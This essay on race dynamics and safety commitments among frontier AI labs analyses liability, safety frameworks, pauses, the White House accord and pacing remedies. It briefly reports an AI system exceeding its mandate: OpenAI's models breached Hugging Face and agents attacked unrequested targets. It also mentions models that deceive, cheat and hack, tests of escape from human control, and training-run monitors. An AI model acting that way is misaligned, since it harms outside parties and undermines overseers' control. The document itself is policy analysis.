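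Lawsuits can make a lab pay for harm to strangers, but only up to what the lab owns. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the lab's expected loss is only $10 billion, so the threat of lawsuits gives it at most a tenth of the incentive it should have. The incentive is weaker still if the courts might not hold the lab responsible. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was unclear who would be liable for accidents caused by autonomous systems.

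Insurers could charge careless labs more before anything went wrong. That should work for common accidents, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, because insurers can learn from past claims. But they have no past claims to use in pricing an AI catastrophe, and any policy has a maximum payout. Courts and insurers therefore do more to encourage labs to protect themselves than to protect the public.

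### How safety frameworks spread

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards it will apply when its models reach specified levels of danger. Frameworks are a good test of Amodei's theory because Anthropic published the first one and anyone can compare the texts.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 promised stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy committed the company to pausing development if those safeguards weren't ready.

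OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, credits the company's own example. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", although Google DeepMind's came eight months after Anthropic's first policy.

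The order of events doesn't prove imitation, because governments were pressing all the labs for safety policies during the same months. The policies themselves contain more direct evidence that ideas spread between rivals, and not only from Anthropic. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced separate reports on what a model can do and on whether its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adopted both kinds of report six months later and notes in a footnote that they parallel Anthropic's policy. Another footnote credits Meta's framework for some of the criteria that OpenAI uses to decide which dangers to track.

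As Anthropic had hoped, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. A new framework is now weaker evidence of a race to the top, since a company may publish one only to obey the law.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic loosened theirs

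OpenAI's 2025 framework defines two levels of danger. A model with "High" capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, while one with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may require weaker safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, but only if:

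- it rigorously confirms what the rival has done;
- the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly admits the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unguarded model raises the danger to everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This makes sense for misuse, since a strict filter on ChatGPT prevents fewer cyberattacks if criminals can already get help from another company's model. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own models easier to control.

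The last condition keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than its rival's, but it also ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful competitor. If labs rated their safeguards from 0 to 10 and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3, this condition alone would let OpenAI drop from 8 to just above 3. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent a drop that large, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

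The framework also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was by then rewriting the framework. OpenAI had said in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before reaching that level, so the rewrite didn't break a promise. But a lab that revises its limits as its models approach them is less constrained than the original text suggests.

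Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what other labs did. It gave three main reasons:

1. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. A model might pass quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, and more powerful models would already be available by the time a laboratory trial had finished.
2. Governments had come to put competitiveness and growth before safety.
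3. A single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of protection against theft by governments "currently not possible".

Competition made the third problem worse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one lab paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

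The new policy ties Anthropic's promises to its position in the race. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
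| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show that its risks are contained | Delay as needed until its own safety is at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The last two rows make the race to the top part of Anthropic's policy by requiring the company to follow careful rivals. But Anthropic does not promise to delay if it is in a close race with even one careless lab, which is when the formal models predict the most pressure to cut corners.

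Anthropic's argument is reasonable, because a lab that stops alone can't make its rivals safe, but stopping alone may still do some good. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieved about a quarter of what a rule for all three would. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before competition had made it impossible to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he would rather it do so openly than silently.

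Anthropic's revisions to the policy have both loosened requirements and added oversight. In May 2025, it stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, saying that the dangers the standard addressed didn't mainly involve theft by employees. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

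Labs copied the less expensive parts of these frameworks, such as reports and filters, and weakened the commitment to pause, which could cost them most. Anthropic says it could afford its current safeguards against biological and chemical weapons on its own, which helps explain why similar filters have spread. A pause benefits the public far more than the lab that pauses, so competition should encourage pauses less than any other safety measure.

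### Is safety becoming a selling point in China?

Chinese labs began to publish more about safety in the autumn of 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg opinion column, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. She then lists some recent changes:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model. It was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent tests for extreme risks.
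- DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.
- Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added new safeguards to its latest leading model and kept the more powerful version closed.

Pressure from Beijing, as well as a race to the top, could explain why several companies acted within a few weeks. Chinese officials had recently announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system, and a government policy document in September added loss of control to its list of risks. Thorbecke points out that the Communist Party has its own reasons to dislike machines it can't control. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, because rivals can't copy a closed model and customers have to pay Alibaba to use it.

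These examples weaken the claim that Chinese labs will ignore safety whatever American labs do, though none of them shows that customers chose a Chinese model because it was safer. DeepSeek's test and Tencent's independent review are especially notable because they concern loss of control, which customers have little reason to pay a company to prevent.

### Imitation or paperwork?

A lab can copy a rival's framework in a few weeks without changing how it builds models, but outside tests can reveal this. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had similar frameworks, but in FAR.AI's tests OpenAI's safeguards held while Google's were easy to break.

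The clearest sign of real imitation would be a lab giving up something valuable to match a rival's safety practice when no law required the practice and the lab's customers hadn't asked for it. The evidence would be stronger if the lab kept the practice after the rival dropped it.

Anthropic's actions in November 2026 offered a chance to look for such a sign. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, a judgment based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The revised policy had left the decision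 to pause up to Anthropic, so the company went further than its written promises suggested.

The technology scholar Dave Karpf doubts that the public should rely on such choices. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written before the pause, he points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to list its shares while it asked the industry to slow down. A rival could now hold back a comparable model and lose sales, or release one and try to win Anthropic's customers. If it held back, outsiders would still need to know why, because it might have found a fault in the model or not finished it.

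## The 2026 calls to slow down, and what would change the incentives

Anthropic paused releases in November 2026 after four months of appeals for restraint, many from people at the leading labs. Most were for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

### A breach and a petition

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

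A week later, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but wanted to be able to if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

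The signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count from the first evening, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. An unofficial copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, some perhaps because they expected trouble at work.

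Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the wording was far too soft. He wrote that a bridge would close immediately if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, because it let people sign even if they disagreed about how large the danger was.

### OpenAI's partial pause

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, after judging that its Astra model's hacking ability might be "Critical".

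OpenAI gave more details on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on models close to deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, Axios reported. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, says this was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety.

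The slowdown delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than months, since Astra went on sale 27 days after the first announcement. Experts told Fortune that investigating the breach had probably used between $4 million and $15 million worth of compute. A new rule for stopping work may matter more in the long term, because it gives managers with a launch date to meet less room to argue for carrying on. Automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

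OpenAI decided for itself what to pause and when to resume. In September, the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the breach. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that company emails showed executives asking for faster model testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

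### Amodei's three steps and a lawsuit

On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because, in the Hugging Face breach, a group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

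Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two with them. Bostrom had given much the same reason for pausing later rather than earlier.

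The essay sets out three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

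Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other labs. Banking supervisors already do something similar when they work inside the banks they oversee.

The second step soon ran into antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, and Sam Altman had replied that safety work did not need to wait for one.

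Altman has a point about work a lab can do alone, such as monitoring its own models. But a waiver matters for decisions each lab would make only if the others did too. A shared launch delay could protect the public, but it would also spare every lab from competition while it lasted, and a court can't easily tell which of the two the labs intended.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies agreed on the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They promised technical controls on their models, internal teams to monitor them, outside assessments and a review by an independent committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. He predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner,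 Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility.

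The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with a federal task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

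The companies will choose and pay the auditors, who may be lenient with a client they want to keep. Desai (2026) asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO*, and the problem is described as a "giant loophole" in the article's headline. Desai is chief executive of an assessment firm that sells accredited AI audits, and so has an interest in stricter rules about who may do them.

### How to measure a limit

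Amodei went further in November and proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic's own pause, announced on 30 November, applied to general releases and left the company free to continue its research.

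On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also tied a shared pause to what models can do. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

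Any such limit needs a measure of ability. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, an idea from Pachocki, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gave every such word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor would have a lower figure.

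Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He said relying on it would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at writing software or hacking without making it better at predicting text.

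Limits on computing power have a different weakness, in that they constrain labs less as algorithms improve. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a lab held to a fixed amount of training compute could, after two years, build a model that would have needed 36 times as much compute at the start.

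By early December, few of these steps bound anyone:

| Step | Whom it binds | Who checks | Cost to those who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nobody | Nobody | Possible trouble at work |
| OpenAI's partial pause, August | OpenAI, under its own framework | OpenAI | Weeks of delay, more compute for monitoring |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Anthropic, on evaluators only | The evaluators | Staff time and exposure of its faults |
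| White House accord, September | Six companies, voluntarily | Auditors whom they hire | Fees and staff, but no required delay |
| Amodei's second essay, November | Anthropic, through voluntary first steps | Evaluators, for some of them | Small until the steps cause a delay |
| Anthropic's pause on releases, November | Anthropic | Customers can see what is on sale | Lost sales |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal, November | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing until labs agree |
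| Kaplan's reply, December | Nobody | Other labs can compare the figures | Disclosure to rivals |

### Do the leaders want restraint or protection?

In the formal models, a lab that won't slow down alone might gladly do so under a common rule, which is a sympathetic explanation for these calls. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus of this kind in July.

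Critics suspect that the leading labs want to protect their position, and Karpf's point about the timing of Anthropic's appeal gives that suspicion some support. Speed limits favour whoever is in front. If a lab has a six-month lead and a rule halves everyone's speed, its closest rival needs 12 months to reach the leader's current position.

A limit on how capable AI systems can be lets rivals catch up once the leader reaches it. Altman and Brockman's proposal would therefore protect a leader less than Amodei's speed limits would, unless the leader was also the first to show adequate safeguards.

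The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| If leaders mainly want a common rule | If they mainly want protection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| They accept rules that restrict themselves | They seek rules that mostly restrict others | Amodei wants limits on every frontier lab, but also export controls |
| They want a law with penalties | They prefer to police themselves | All six companies signed a voluntary accord; Amodei also wants legislation |
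| Staff at trailing labs support pacing too | Support comes mainly from the leaders | Many Meta employees signed the statement, but SpaceXAI's were conspicuously missing |
| They give up a little before a rule exists | They give up nothing that rivals could use | OpenAI delayed training; Anthropic held back models |
| They still want the rule after falling behind | They lose interest | Nobody has yet had to choose |

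On the whole, Anthropic's conduct fits the first explanation better, because it opened itself to evaluators and gave up sales before any law required either. But some of its other requests would hold back its competitors. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic didn't sign an industry letter supporting open-weight models. The company said it had never advocated a ban on them, but it asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the output of someone else's. This might prevent theft and misuse, but it would also protect Anthropic's revenue.

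OpenAI's record is more mixed. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation in the same year he proposed limits on superhuman AI. The two positions are compatible if he wants labs to agree on limits among themselves, but such limits would be hard to enforce without a law.

The stock listings don't settle the question. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic aimed for a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning can make a company's technology sound powerful, but it also protects the company from lawsuits. Altman said OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who can also demand growth.

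Self-interest explains the employees' statement less well. Many signers probably own shares, but a quarter of the first group gained no public credit from signing. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big training improvements were easier to find but now half wished they were harder.

A leading developer can want both restraint and to stay ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Someone who wanted restraint but feared losing would write that, and so would someone who wanted to stay ahead. A rule's contents therefore deserve more attention than its sponsors' sincerity. For example, a rule that applies only to systems above a high capability threshold, and that lets trailing labs catch up, would do little to protect a leader.

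### What each remedy would change

The earlier example of two labs racing for $100 billion helps compare the remedies. A lab that skips its safety tests gains $22 billion if its rival runs them and $30 billion if its rival skips them too.

| Remedy | What it changes for a lab | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Gives it evidence of what its rivals are doing | Working at Anthropic; voluntary elsewhere |
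| Speed limits | Reduces what it gains by hurrying | Proposed |
| Legislation | Adds penalties, including for labs that sign nothing | Some state laws; no federal law on pacing |
| Liability | Makes it pay for harm to others | Uncertain; a class action against OpenAI |
| Antitrust guidance | Lowers the legal risk of agreeing with rivals | Under discussion |
| Agreement with China | Reduces the fear that restraint hands victory to a foreign rival | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents |

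Evaluators alone wouldn't stop the labs in this example from skipping the tests, because a lab does better by skipping them even when it is certain that its rival will run them. In the version with a 50% risk of catastrophe, a lab should test only if it trusts its rival to test too. Evaluators would help more there because they could provide that trust.

A fine of more than $30 billion for skipping the tests would make testing the lab's better choice whatever its rival did, provided the lab was certain to pay. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $60 billion. Better inspection therefore lets smaller fines work, which is a good reason to combine evaluators with a law.

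Speed limits shrink the head start a lab gets by skipping the tests, which can be enough to keep both labs testing. In Gan's model, audits without a speed limit would leave most of the danger.

Federal legislation could reach companies outside the accord, such as Microsoft and Amazon. Its supporters include the sponsors of three state AI laws, who called the summer's incidents "a warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), and the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer, who asked for "clear, mandatory rules" in a statement (2026) backing the employees' petition. But Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse, Duball reported.

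Liability could change the incentives without a new agreement between labs. The plaintiffs in the class action over the Hugging Face breach allege that OpenAI violated California's computer fraud law and can't excuse itself by saying its models acted on their own. If they win, every lab will have a stronger reason to contain its models during testing. Lawsuits do much less to prevent the worst cases, because a lab can't pay more than it owns.

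Antitrust guidance could remove an obstacle to an agreement, but it wouldn't give labs a reason to stick to it. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems a sensible compromise. Regulators could say that labs may share test results and incident reports, while closely watching any deal that delays products or divides up customers.

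A purely American rule would hold only as long as the American lead lasted. In December, Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. If Chinese labs kept their pace, the lead would last about three months if American labs stopped, and about six if they slowed to half speed. It could last longer, because American labs have stronger models that they haven't released and Chinese labs may make some of their progress by copying American models.

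China would need something in return for joining. If both countries moved at half speed, the American lead would last twice as long, so Beijing could reasonably see pacing as a way to keep China behind. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate while holding firm on export controls, which would add to that suspicion. China would more easily accept an agreement that let both countries reach the same ceiling and then wait for better safeguards, but the United States would have to give up some of the lead that its officials say they are racing to keep.
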